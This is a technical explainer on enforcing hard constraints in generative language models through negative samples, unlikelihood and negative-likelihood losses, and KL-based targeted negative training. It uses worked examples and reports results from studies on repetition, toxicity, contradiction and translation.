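# Enforcing hard constraints on generative models with negative samples and auxiliary losses

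## What a hard constraint asks of a generative model

A generative model produces text, images, code or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. A hard constraint on such a model is a rule that forbids some of its possible outputs without exception. Developers can discard forbidden outputs after the model generates them, or they can train the model to stop producing them. Training uses negative samples, which are forbidden outputs (or the forbidden parts of them) whose probability the training lowers. It also uses auxiliary losses, which are extra terms in the training objective that penalise violations or preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Probabilities sum to one, so lowering some of them raises others, and many of the problems with these methods depend on which outputs become more likely as a result.

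### From scores to sequences

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into a next-token distribution by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total:

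p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, times the probability of stopping at the end.

Suppose, as a running example, that only four tokens are possible at some point in a sentence. Token A, which the rule forbids, has probability 0.10, and the permitted tokens B, C and D have 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. A greedy decoder, in the terms of *The Token Not Taken* (2026), always takes the most probable token, so it outputs B and never breaks the rule at this step. A sampling decoder draws A one time in ten. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the chance of A rises to about 17%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 2%. The violation rate, which is the probability that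 an output drawn from the model is forbidden, therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

### Permitted and forbidden outputs

*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) separates hard constraints, which must hold exactly, from soft ones, which give graded feedback. For a program, passing every required test is a hard constraint, while the share of tests passed is a soft signal. The soft signal is useful because it can guide training or search before any output fully complies. A good average can make up for a few bad outputs under a soft constraint, but not under a hard one.

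The simplest hard constraint is a banned phrase. The 36 test constraints in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) include two of this kind, one forbidding a word in any capitalisation and the other forbidding a letter. A few lines of code can check either rule, but the rules apply to characters, while the model generates tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the string "Hello, world" has hundreds of different spellings in tokens. The standard spelling is the most likely, but the model gives every spelling some probability, so a model penalised only for the standard one can still produce the phrase with another.

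Code that must compile is a harder case. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the permitted set as all programs that satisfy the language's grammar and its semantic rules, such as those on types. A compiler can check mechanically whether a program is in this set, but a program can fail without any single token being wrong. For example, an opening brace causes an error only if the program ends without closing it. Shao and colleagues make the same point about security flaws, which often depend on how data moves through a whole program.

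A compiler can't check whether a reply is unsafe. Someone must decide what counts as unsafe, and then people or another model must judge each case. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) trained a classifier to mark toxic passages. It scored about 66 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A model could still produce plenty of toxic text even if that classifier found no violations. Developers of deployed systems acknowledge that a model's behaviour can differ from the rules set for it. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave, the company warns that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

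The same definition applies to other kinds of output. In *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) use it for simulated traffic, where a valid trajectory must keep a car on the road and avoid collisions.

Even with a perfect checker, sampling cannot establish that a violation rate is exactly zero. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* about their own setting, in which an algorithm may ask an oracle whether any given output is invalid. If the true rate is ε, N independent draws are all valid with probability (1 − ε)^N. It takes about 3,000 valid draws, with no violations, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million.

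### The closest distribution that obeys the rule

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) defines the hard constraint as a condition that the new model must give zero probability to every output that isn't permitted. A useless model can meet this condition, for example by always repeating the same permitted sentence. The paper therefore also requires the update to otherwise distort the original model as little as possible.

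The usual measure of distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution q and the original distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs over all outputs x, and an output with q(x) = 0 adds nothing. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping them generally changes its value. KL(q ‖ p), with the new model first, is the reverse KL; KL(p ‖ q), with the original first, is the forward KL.

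Zhang and colleagues define the ideal update as the distribution with the smallest reverse KL among all those that give every forbidden output probability zero. The solution takes only a few lines, which follow a proof that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. Let Z be the total probability that the original model gives to permitted outputs. Define the filtered distribution f by removing the forbidden outputs and rescaling the rest:

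f(x) = p(x) / Z if x is permitted, and f(x) = 0 if x is forbidden.

Any q that obeys the rule has all its probability on permitted outputs, and for those p(x) = Z · f(x). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / (Z · f(x)) ) = KL(q ‖ f) + log(1/Z)

The term log(1/Z) is the same for every q. KL(q ‖ f) is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals f. The filtered distribution f is therefore the single best choice, and log(1/Z) is the smallest KL divergence from the original model that any distribution obeying the rule can have.

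In the four-token example Z is 0.90. Dividing the permitted probabilities by 0.90 gives the ideal result: 0 for A, 0.667 for B, 0.278 for C and 0.056 for D. Its divergence from the original is log(1/0.90), or 0.105 in natural-log units (nats). Other ways of removing A cost more:

| What happens to the probabilities | A | B | C | D | Reverse KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 0 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.105 |
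| All of A's share goes to B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.108 |
| All of A's share goes to D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.165 |
| Everything goes to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Equal shares for B, C and D | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.532 |

Giving A's whole share to B is almost as good as the ideal by this measure. The difference is hard to notice at a single step, but a model makes such choices hundreds of times in one answer, and the divergences add up.

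The formula p(x)/Z gives the conditional probability of x given that the output is permitted, so the ideal update conditions the original model on obeying the rule. One way to sample exactly from this filtered distribution is to draw outputs from the original model, discarding forbidden ones, until a permitted one appears. This takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 1.1 in the example but a thousand when only one output in a thousand complies. Avoiding these repeated draws is one reason to want a trained model that complies on the first draw.

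*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied this projection, an older idea from information theory, to controlling pretrained language models. Vieira and colleagues reach the same kind of distribution without relying on reverse KL. They look for a distribution over permitted strings that keeps the relative probability of every pair, and they show that only conditioning produces one. For example, B is twelve times as likely as D both in the original model and after filtering.

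A more serious concern is that staying close to the original model is desirable only to the extent that the model was good. Khalifa and colleagues explain that open-ended writing has no reference answers to compare with, so earlier researchers treated the pretrained model as the standard of fluency. This seems reasonable for a rule that the model seldom breaks. But if the model complies only once in a thousand attempts, the filtered distribution consists of those rare outputs, and nothing guarantees that they are well written or helpful.

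### Why the order of the two distributions matters

Forward KL cannot pick out the ideal update, because it is infinite for every distribution that obeys the rule. In the example, A contributes 0.10 × log(0.10 / q(A)) to KL(p ‖ q). Each tenfold cut in q(A) adds 0.23 nats to that term, which becomes infinite at q(A) = 0, so every row of the table above would get the same infinite score. *TMPO* (2026) states the general result that, wherever the first distribution has some probability, the penalty grows without limit as the second's probability goes to zero, while outputs with zero probability under the first add nothing.

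The asymmetry returns when the filtered distribution f becomes the training target. A model that has cut A to 0.001 and kept B, C and D in proportion is nearly ideal for practical purposes. Its KL(f ‖ model) is only 0.001 nats, but its KL(model ‖ f) is infinite because the model still gives A some probability and f gives it none. For a model that outputs B every time, KL(model ‖ f) is only 0.405 nats, while KL(f ‖ model) is infinite because the model never outputs C or D. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains that a divergence with the model first penalises probability where the target has little or none, but puts little penalty on dropping permitted outputs. A divergence with the target first penalises dropped outputs, but often leaves some probability on bad ones.

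### Why training stops short of zero

The exponential function is positive for every finite number, so a softmax with finite logits gives every token a probability above zero. If training lowers the logit of A by 5 and leaves the other three unchanged, the probability of A falls from 0.10 to about 0.00075. Lowering the logit by 10 brings it to about five in a million, and lowering it by 20 to about two in ten billion. B, C and D keep their relative proportions, so the model approaches the filtered distribution but never reaches it.

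Kim and colleagues consider a rule that bans the token "bad". One could collect many outputs from the original model, delete those that contain the token and train the model further on the rest. The new model would produce the token less often, but its softmax would never give the token a probability of exactly zero. They conclude that this kind of training can never fully eliminate any sequence that the original model could produce. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a mechanism that does produce exact zeros, called sparsemax, which replaces the softmax and gives low-scoring tokens a probability of zero. A program can also block a token during generation, although this generally yields a different distribution over whole outputs than deleting the outputs that contain it.

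The remaining probability of A matters more when outputs are longer and when people draw more of them. If a chance of 0.00075 recurred at each of 1,000 positions, about 53% of outputs would contain A somewhere. With the logit lowered by 10, about 0.5% would. A rate of 0.5% may be tolerable for a banned word in a chat program, but for a rule about dangerous instructions in a system that answers millions of requests, it would mean thousands of violations.

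Kim and colleagues prove that there is a separate obstacle to matching the filtered distribution over whole sequences. They construct a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a quickly checked rule that permits only correct solutions. The filtered distribution then contains only solvable puzzles. A model that reproduced it token by token would have to give unsolvable puzzles probability zero and solvable ones more than zero, so its probabilities would reveal which puzzles are solvable. An efficient model could do this only if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. The construction is a worst case, so the theorem does not cover banning a single word. However, Dymetman reports a suspicion in the literature that ordinary models cannot exactly represent the filtered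 distribution even when the rule only checks for a single word.

### Learning from a reward

Some constraint-enforcement methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and learns from a score for each. The basic version is the policy gradient, and its simplest algorithm is REINFORCE. The model, or policy π, samples an output y, and a checker returns a reward R(y), say 1 if y is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden. Training then moves the model's parameters along the average of (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y), where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The baseline b is typically an average reward, so outputs that score above average gain probability and the others lose it. In the four-token example, the average reward is 0.90. If training adjusts the four logits directly, the expected push is −0.09 on A, +0.06 on B, +0.025 on C and +0.005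 on D. The push on B is twelve times the push on D only because the model samples B more often, and the ratio of their probabilities starts to drift from the original one, which the filtered distribution preserves. The reward does not correct this drift because, as Dymetman shows, every distribution that obeys the rule gets the same perfect score, whether it keeps the full variety of permitted outputs or produces only one.

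### What an update can damage

In the example so far, training could lower the logit of A without changing anything else. A real network computes all its logits, in all contexts, from the same parameters, so a change that suppresses one output alters others. The violation rate does not measure these side effects. An update can bring it close to zero and still damage the quality of the outputs, their diversity, or permitted outputs that resemble forbidden ones.

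Quality suffers when the removed probability goes to tokens that make poor text, such as stray symbols. Zhang and colleagues saw this in 2024 with T5, a small language model of 220 million parameters that they had trained to summarise news articles. A plain penalty on invented facts, combined with ordinary training on the other tokens, cut the share of summaries containing them from 21% to 3%, but raised the number of repeated words in the summaries from 76 to 1,297. Their alternative, targeted negative training, trains the model towards the filtered distribution for each next token.

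A loss of diversity corresponds to the row of the table in which everything goes to B. Each output may still be excellent on its own. Kruszewski and colleagues cite several findings that models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems become more accurate on a single attempt but gain less from further attempts, because the attempts have become more alike. This matters most for problems that can be solved only by an unusual approach. In their own work on machine-checked mathematical proofs, they expect that some harder theorems can be proved only by rare derivations.

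In the example, similar outputs would be damaged if C shared a topic or a phrase with A and lost probability along with it. Removing whole texts from the training data can have this effect, because it removes acceptable language along with the bad. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xu and others on models trained further on text with toxic material removed. Those models became worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse at predicting text that mentioned minority groups. The damage grew as training continued.

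## The unlikelihood loss and plain negative likelihood

The simplest way to train a model to avoid a forbidden item is to flip the sign of the ordinary training loss. A language model normally learns by minimising −log p(x) for each token x of some good text, which makes x more likely. Minimising the negative likelihood loss, log p(x), makes x less likely. Many papers call this procedure gradient ascent. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p(x)), serves the same purpose. Since 1 − p(x) is the probability that the model produces something other than x, minimising this loss amounts to ordinary training on the event of avoiding x.

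Token A in the running example has probability 0.10, so its negative likelihood loss is log 0.10, or −2.30, and its unlikelihood loss is −log 0.90, or 0.105. As A's probability approaches zero, the unlikelihood loss approaches its minimum of zero, while the negative likelihood loss falls without limit.

### Same direction, different step length

A training step moves each logit against the gradient of the loss. For a softmax, the derivative of log p(A) with respect to A's own logit is 1 − p(A), and with respect to the logit of any other token i it is −p(i). A step on the negative likelihood therefore pushes the logits in proportion to

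−(1 − p(A)) for A, and +p(i) for every other token i.

The chain rule gives the unlikelihood step. The derivative of −log(1 − p(A)) is p(A)/(1 − p(A)) times the derivative of log p(A), so the pushes are

−p(A) for A, and +p(i) · p(A)/(1 − p(A)) for every other token i.

In the example, negative likelihood pushes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.90, +0.60, +0.25 and +0.05. Unlikelihood pushes them by 0.11 times as much: −0.10, +0.067, +0.028 and +0.006. Because this factor is the same for every logit, the two losses push both the logits and the network's parameters in exactly the same direction for a single forbidden token in a single context. In a batch with many forbidden tokens, the factor varies between them, so the two losses' combined updates can point in different directions.

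| Probability of A | Push on A's logit from negative likelihood | Push on A's logit from unlikelihood | Ratio, p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 | 99 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Unlikelihood thus pushes hardest against likely tokens and weakens as they become rare, while negative likelihood approaches full strength as a token's probability nears zero. If training adjusts the logits directly in small steps with a fixed learning rate, negative likelihood needs roughly the same number of steps for each further tenfold cut in p(A), whereas unlikelihood needs about ten times as many for each cut as for the one before. Unlikelihood's shrinking gradient is a weakness for enforcing a hard constraint, because it fades while some violations remain, but it also protects the rest of the model, because a token that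 has nearly vanished no longer drives changes in parameters that other outputs share.

A policy-gradient method with a reward of −1 whenever the model samples A, and 0 otherwise, gives a similar weight. It takes a full negative-likelihood step each time the model samples A, which happens with probability p(A), so the expected weight is p(A), or 0.10 in the example. The expected pushes are the same as those from the earlier reward of 1 for permitted tokens. For a rare token, the reward and the unlikelihood loss have almost equal strength on average, but the loss applies a small push every time, while the reward applies a large one only when the model samples the token.

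The gradient of the unlikelihood loss on any logit never exceeds p, the probability of the forbidden token, in size. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, describe gradients that explode as p approaches 1, but the ratio p/(1 − p), which does grow without limit, multiplies a step that shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves a general version: if the forbidden tokens have total probability m, the absolute values of the logit gradients of −log(1 − m) add up to 2m. The loss value can still become infinite when a computer rounds p to 1, so *Pivot-SD* (2026) clips the probability just below 1. A more practical danger is that the loss pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most certain about. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) gives punctuation and spaces as examples,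 and warns that penalising them makes a model unlearn how to punctuate.

The losses also differ on phrases. The log-probability of a phrase is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so negative likelihood gives the same result whether one applies it to the whole phrase or to each token in turn. Unlikelihood has almost no effect when applied to a whole phrase. If a phrase has 20 tokens with probability 0.5 each, its total probability is about one in a million, and so is the weight of the step. Applied token by token, unlikelihood has a weight of 1 at each position. Researchers therefore use the token-by-token form, but it can penalise harmless tokens inside a bad phrase, so the choice of tokens to penalise matters a lot.

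### Repetition

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, models of that time often fell into loops. For example, one continuation about the languages in a song soon repeated only the word "Portuguese".

The token-level version of unlikelihood training uses human-written text. At each position, the negative candidates are all the tokens that have already occurred in the passage, except the correct next one. The objective adds the candidates' unlikelihood terms, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary loss on the correct token. These candidates are easy to find, but because the contexts are all human-written, the model never trains on contexts that contain its own mistakes.

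The sequence-level version takes its negative candidates from text the model generates. The model reads 50 tokens written by a person and greedily adds 100 more. A token in this continuation becomes a negative candidate if it belongs to a run of tokens that has already appeared. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned their models for only 1,500 updates. On average, half of the updates used this loss and half used the original training loss.

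The experiments used a 16-layer model and Wikipedia text. The table shows what share of the four-token sequences in a continuation were repeats. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several partial texts and returns the best-scoring one. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text.

| Training | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
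| Ordinary likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| With token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| With sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| With both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – | – |

Crowdworkers chose the text of the model trained with both versions over the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons. Sequence-level training also cut repeats in GPT-2, an existing language model from OpenAI, from 50.6% to 4.2%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut them only to 46.0%. Perplexity improved less with the penalty, falling from 20.8 to 18.5, compared with 15.8 without it.

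Repetition is not a true hard constraint, since people repeat themselves too. If it were, a remaining rate of 1.3% would count as failure. It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on choosing the right negatives. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the generated tokens, greedy repetition on their validation text still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from lowering any probabilities that were too high. But penalising a random 90% left repetition at 43.4% and halved the number of distinct tokens the model used.

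Some rule violations can't be traced to particular tokens. A classifier may score a whole reply as toxic, for example, without identifying a word to penalise. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) proposed adding a reward for such cases, but tested it only on repetition. Training alternates between ordinary likelihood, sequence-level unlikelihood and a policy-gradient step whose reward is one minus the share of repeated four-token sequences. On the small GPT-2 model, adding the reward cut repeats under greedy decoding from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%. Under a common form of sampling that excludes only the least likely tokens, both methods gave about 0.6%.

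One likely reason for this difference is that Lagutin and colleagues generated their training continuations greedily. Only the model's first-choice tokens could be penalised, so the training addressed the failures of greedy decoding. Sampling the continuations instead reduced repetition less. Rewarding each token separately also did worse than giving the whole continuation a single reward. Proximal policy optimisation, a more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithm, made perplexity unstable.

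### Vocabulary and contradiction in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the loss to conversation in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They took a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and fine-tuned it with likelihood plus an unlikelihood term, using a different source of negatives for each fault they targeted.

To reduce repetition, the method used as negatives any tokens in the model's own replies that belonged to a sequence it had already used. On a dataset of long answers to questions, repeats within a reply fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, and word overlap with human answers rose. A second version penalised copying from the conversation or from background documents. On a dataset of conversations based on Wikipedia, it reduced copying from 44.1% to 22.9% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising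 both together lowered repetition to 0.9%.

The vocabulary penalty targeted the overuse of common words. Every generated token was a candidate for the penalty, with a weight that depended on how much more often the model used it than people do. The most common words, which make up 40% of human usage, made up 49.1% of the model's. The strongest penalty reduced this to 39.9%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. The loss controlled the size of the reduction but not which words replaced the common ones. Words of medium frequency rose above the human rate, while the rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, compared with 10% in human text.

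Contradiction is closer to a hard constraint, and no simple count can detect it. Li and colleagues used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent, neutral or contradictory. In one contradictory pair, a speaker says "I do not like running" and then "I love running". They trained with likelihood on the acceptable pairs and applied unlikelihood to every token of the second sentence in the contradictory ones. The average perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of neutral sentences rose only from 36.7 to 39.4. The model gave a neutral sentence a better score than a contradictory one in 18% of pairs before training and 78% afterwards, so it still ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly. The test scored sentences supplied to the model, so it does not measure how often the model's own replies contain contradictions.

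### Translation into the wrong language

Labeling examples is expensive, but a rule can sometimes turn good examples into bad ones. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (Zan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies translation models trained only on pairs that include English. If the input has a tag for French, such a model can attempt to translate from Chinese to French, a pair that was not in its training data. But its output is often in another language, usually English, despite the tag.

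Zan and colleagues built negative examples by replacing the language tag of a correct translation with that of a random third language. An English sentence tagged as German, for example, is a forbidden output even though every word is a good translation. They applied the unlikelihood loss to the tokens of the mistagged translation and the likelihood loss to the original pair. The two examples differ only in the tag, so training can reduce both losses only by making the choice of words depend on the tag.

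On a benchmark of five languages, the share of translations in the wrong language fell from 62.2% to 2.2%, and BLEU, a quality score that measures overlap with human translations, rose from 7.6 to 16.7. BLEU for translation to and from English barely changed, from 32.4 to 32.3. The extra training took 0.8 hours of processor time, compared with 276 for the original model. On a harder benchmark with about 95 languages, the share of wrong-language outputs fell from 93.7% to 14.6%. Some of the remaining 14.6% comes from errors by the language detector, which also rejected 4.9% of the human translations.

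On the larger benchmark, translation quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and declined after 3,000, even though the share of wrong-language outputs stayed low. Zan and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to the negatives. They had to choose a stopping point with a separate measure of how clearly the model distinguished the languages internally.

### Why good text must accompany the penalty

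Neither loss specifies what the model should produce instead of A. Unlikelihood reaches its minimum of zero for every distribution that avoids A, including one that outputs D every time. Negative likelihood has no minimum, so training on it keeps changing shared parameters even after A's probability is close to zero. Likelihood training on good text provides a target for what the model should produce.

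Suppose the good text in the example continues with D. The ordinary likelihood step pushes D by +0.95 and A, B and C by −0.10, −0.60 and −0.25. Unlikelihood with a weight of 1 pushes A by another −0.10, which doubles the total push on A. D gains far more than B or C, which the penalty alone would not achieve. However, adding the likelihood loss does not give negative likelihood a minimum, because log p(A) can fall without limit while the ordinary loss stays finite. That combination still needs a small weight, early stopping or a way to reduce the penalty as it takes effect.

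Training on negatives alone moves a model towards particular replacement answers, even though nobody has specified them. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimisation to make two small Llama models forget selected answers. This form of negative likelihood reduces an example's weight once its probability has fallen far below the reference model's. At each checkpoint, they measured whether the next update would make the final model's answers more likely, and it consistently did.

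Sometimes the original model can serve as the target. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, not to complete "iOS is not developed by ..." with "Apple". They applied the unlikelihood loss to automatically negated sentences. On unaltered sentences, they added a KL penalty for departing from the original BERT. On the largest group of test facts, errors on negated statements fell from 21.4% to 11.9%, while accuracy on positive statements stayed at about 29%. The KL penalty alone left the error rate at 21.8%, so the improvement came from the negatives.

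Training on good text as well does not fully prevent unlikelihood training from damaging a model. The summariser that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi trained in 2024 became far more repetitive even with likelihood training on its other tokens. One problem is that good and bad examples share words. If the same token appears in the same context in both, equally weighted likelihood and unlikelihood losses balance at a probability of 0.5, where −log p − log(1 − p) is lowest. If the model was rightly almost certain of a comma, the comma's probability would fall towards 0.5. Tuan and Wang identify strong downward pushes on the probabilities of shared tokens as one reason why language breaks down after unlikelihood training.

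### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Plain negative likelihood is now mostly a component of larger methods. Wang and colleagues list its uses in removing private or copyrighted content, in preference losses and in reinforcement learning, where outputs that score below average receive a negative weight. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) still applies it on its own to samples of undesirable outputs. The researchers first tried REINFORCE on these samples with the average reward as the baseline, but the model learned to produce outputs that were bad without being the worst. Raising the baseline helped. Since this is algebraically the same as adding a negative-likelihood term, they switched to the simpler negative-likelihood loss.

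Recent methods tend to apply the unlikelihood penalty selectively. *Pivot-SD* trains diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. When an answer is wrong, it penalises only selected pivotal tokens, since the rest of a failed solution often contains valid syntax and correct algebra. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) tests unlikelihood as one of three additions to a preference loss. It penalises the reference model's greedy reply only when the model in training gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one.

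Two studies from 2026 report results with and without the loss, and both find a limited benefit. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined a likelihood loss on correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability with a lightly weighted unlikelihood loss on wrong solutions to which it assigned high probability. The aim was to keep the model's reasoning varied before reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.2% accuracy on a single attempt after conventional fine-tuning, 26.2% with the selected correct solutions alone, and 25.6% with the unlikelihood loss added. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.7%, 38.8% and 37.0%. The improvement at this stage came from the choice of correct solutions, and the unlikelihood loss slightly reduced it.

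Zhang tested the loss on rules that a program can check at every token. A model with 0.8 billion parameters translated sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and the program marked which of the model's 32 most likely next tokens would break the notation's rules. Adding the unlikelihood loss on those tokens raised accuracy scores by 3.6 to 11 points after a tenth of the training. The advantage then shrank, because every likelihood step on correct text also lowers the probability of invalid tokens. With 600 training examples, likelihood alone cut the total probability of invalid tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. By the end, it was 0.05% to 0.09% with likelihood alone and about 0.04% with the unlikelihood loss added. The final score rose by 0.74 points on average, but the change in individual runs ranged from −4.15 to +5.01.

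Zhang measured those probabilities after correct beginnings. When a model trained with likelihood on 600 examples wrote complete outputs by itself, 23.9% were invalid. Small risks of error add up over a long output. After a first mistake, the model is also continuing from text unlike anything in its training examples, and neither the likelihood nor this token-level penalty has been applied there.

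## Losses that specify where the removed probability should go

Negative likelihood and unlikelihood lower a token's probability without specifying which tokens should gain it. Likelihood training on good text can specify this, but only where a correct next token is known. In token-level unlikelihood training, human text provided that token. Developers who update a finished model using its own outputs usually know which tokens are wrong but have no corrections. They can apply the likelihood loss to the rest of the output, but the objective still doesn't determine what the model will write in place of the flagged token, and fluency can suffer. When Zhang and colleagues used these penalties without a likelihood term, their model produced purely disfluent text after a few steps.

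Targeted negative training gives the model a complete target distribution for the flagged position. Final token preference optimization, which came a year later, instead lists the tokens that should gain probability and penalises changes to all the others.

### A target for every token

The filtered distribution over whole outputs is far too large to write down. For a single next token it is easy to compute, since one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position of a text. Targeted negative training uses this in five steps:

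1. The original model writes an output for each training input.
2. A person, a classifier or a program marks the forbidden tokens in each output.
3. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original both read these outputs, which gives two next-token distributions for every position.
4. At a marked position, the target is the original's distribution with the marked token deleted and the rest rescaled. At an unmarked position, the target is the original's distribution unchanged.
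5. Training minimises a divergence between the model and the target, added up over all positions, with an adjustable weight on the marked ones.

If the divergence is KL(target ‖ model), the push on each logit is the target probability minus the model's current probability. In the running example, the first push on every logit is exactly the same as from unlikelihood. The two losses differ once the model has drifted. Suppose that updates on other texts have left it with the probabilities in the first row of this table:

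| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Target | 0 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 |
| Push from unlikelihood | −0.05 | +0.037 | +0.012 | +0.002 |
| Push from KL(target ‖ model) | −0.05 | −0.033 | +0.058 | +0.026 |

Unlikelihood raises the probability of token B the most because B is already the most likely token, and this makes the drift worse. The KL loss lowers B's probability and restores the probabilities of C and D.

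The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ target), would be infinite for a target of exactly zero, so Zhang and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to every target probability and rescale. The resulting loss initially pushes A's logit down about ten times as hard as KL(target ‖ model) does (−1.05 instead of −0.10), and still about seven times as hard once A's probability has fallen to 0.001. At the same loss weight, it should therefore remove more of the forbidden token's probability but also disturb the model more.

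Ideally, a token should be marked only if no acceptable text could continue with it. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues mark every token of a bad phrase, which also penalises word beginnings that also occur in harmless words. They also keep training on the text after a marked token. A perfectly updated model would never reach that text, but including it helped keep the model close to the original.

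The order of deletions doesn't affect these targets. Deleting A now and D next month gives 0.706 for B and 0.294 for C, the same as deleting both at once, so a developer can add violations as users report them. Positive examples don't work this way, because the developer knows that a forbidden example should have zero probability but not how much a good one should have.

Even a model that matched every target would not reproduce the filtered distribution over whole outputs, because each target accounts only for the next token. Suppose a reply is equally likely to begin with X or Y, four in five replies beginning with X break the rule at the next token, and replies beginning with Y never do. Deleting the bad replies leaves X at the start of only one reply in six. Targeted negative training leaves X at the start of half the replies, since X itself is harmless, and shifts all the probability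 after X to the permitted continuations, which originally followed X only one time in five. Zhang and colleagues point to a possible remedy in a 2022 paper by Meng and others, whose method estimates at each position the chance that the finished text will comply, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it in combination with targeted negative training.

### Toxic replies and invented facts

The main experiments used T5 with greedy decoding. In one, the researchers trained the model to reply to online comments, and their classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. They then trained it further with each loss at nine weights. For each method, the table below shows the version closest to the original model among those that cut toxicity by at least 75%. BLEU here measures overlap with the original model's replies, and a stray "??" is a run of question marks in the middle of a sentence.

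| Loss on marked tokens | Loss on other tokens | Toxic replies | BLEU | Identical replies | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2.1% | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Likelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20.4% | 1,122 |
| KL(target ‖ model) | Likelihood | 1.8% | 33.8 | 18.2% | 1 |
| KL(model ‖ target) | Likelihood | 1.9% | 39.2 | 22.9% | 1 |
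| KL(model ‖ target) | KL(model ‖ target) | 1.4% | 56.0 | 35.1% | 3 |
| KL(model ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ model) | 1.0% | 60.2 | 39.6% | 3 |
| KL(target ‖ model) | KL(target ‖ model) | 1.9% | 61.1 | 40.1% | 3 |

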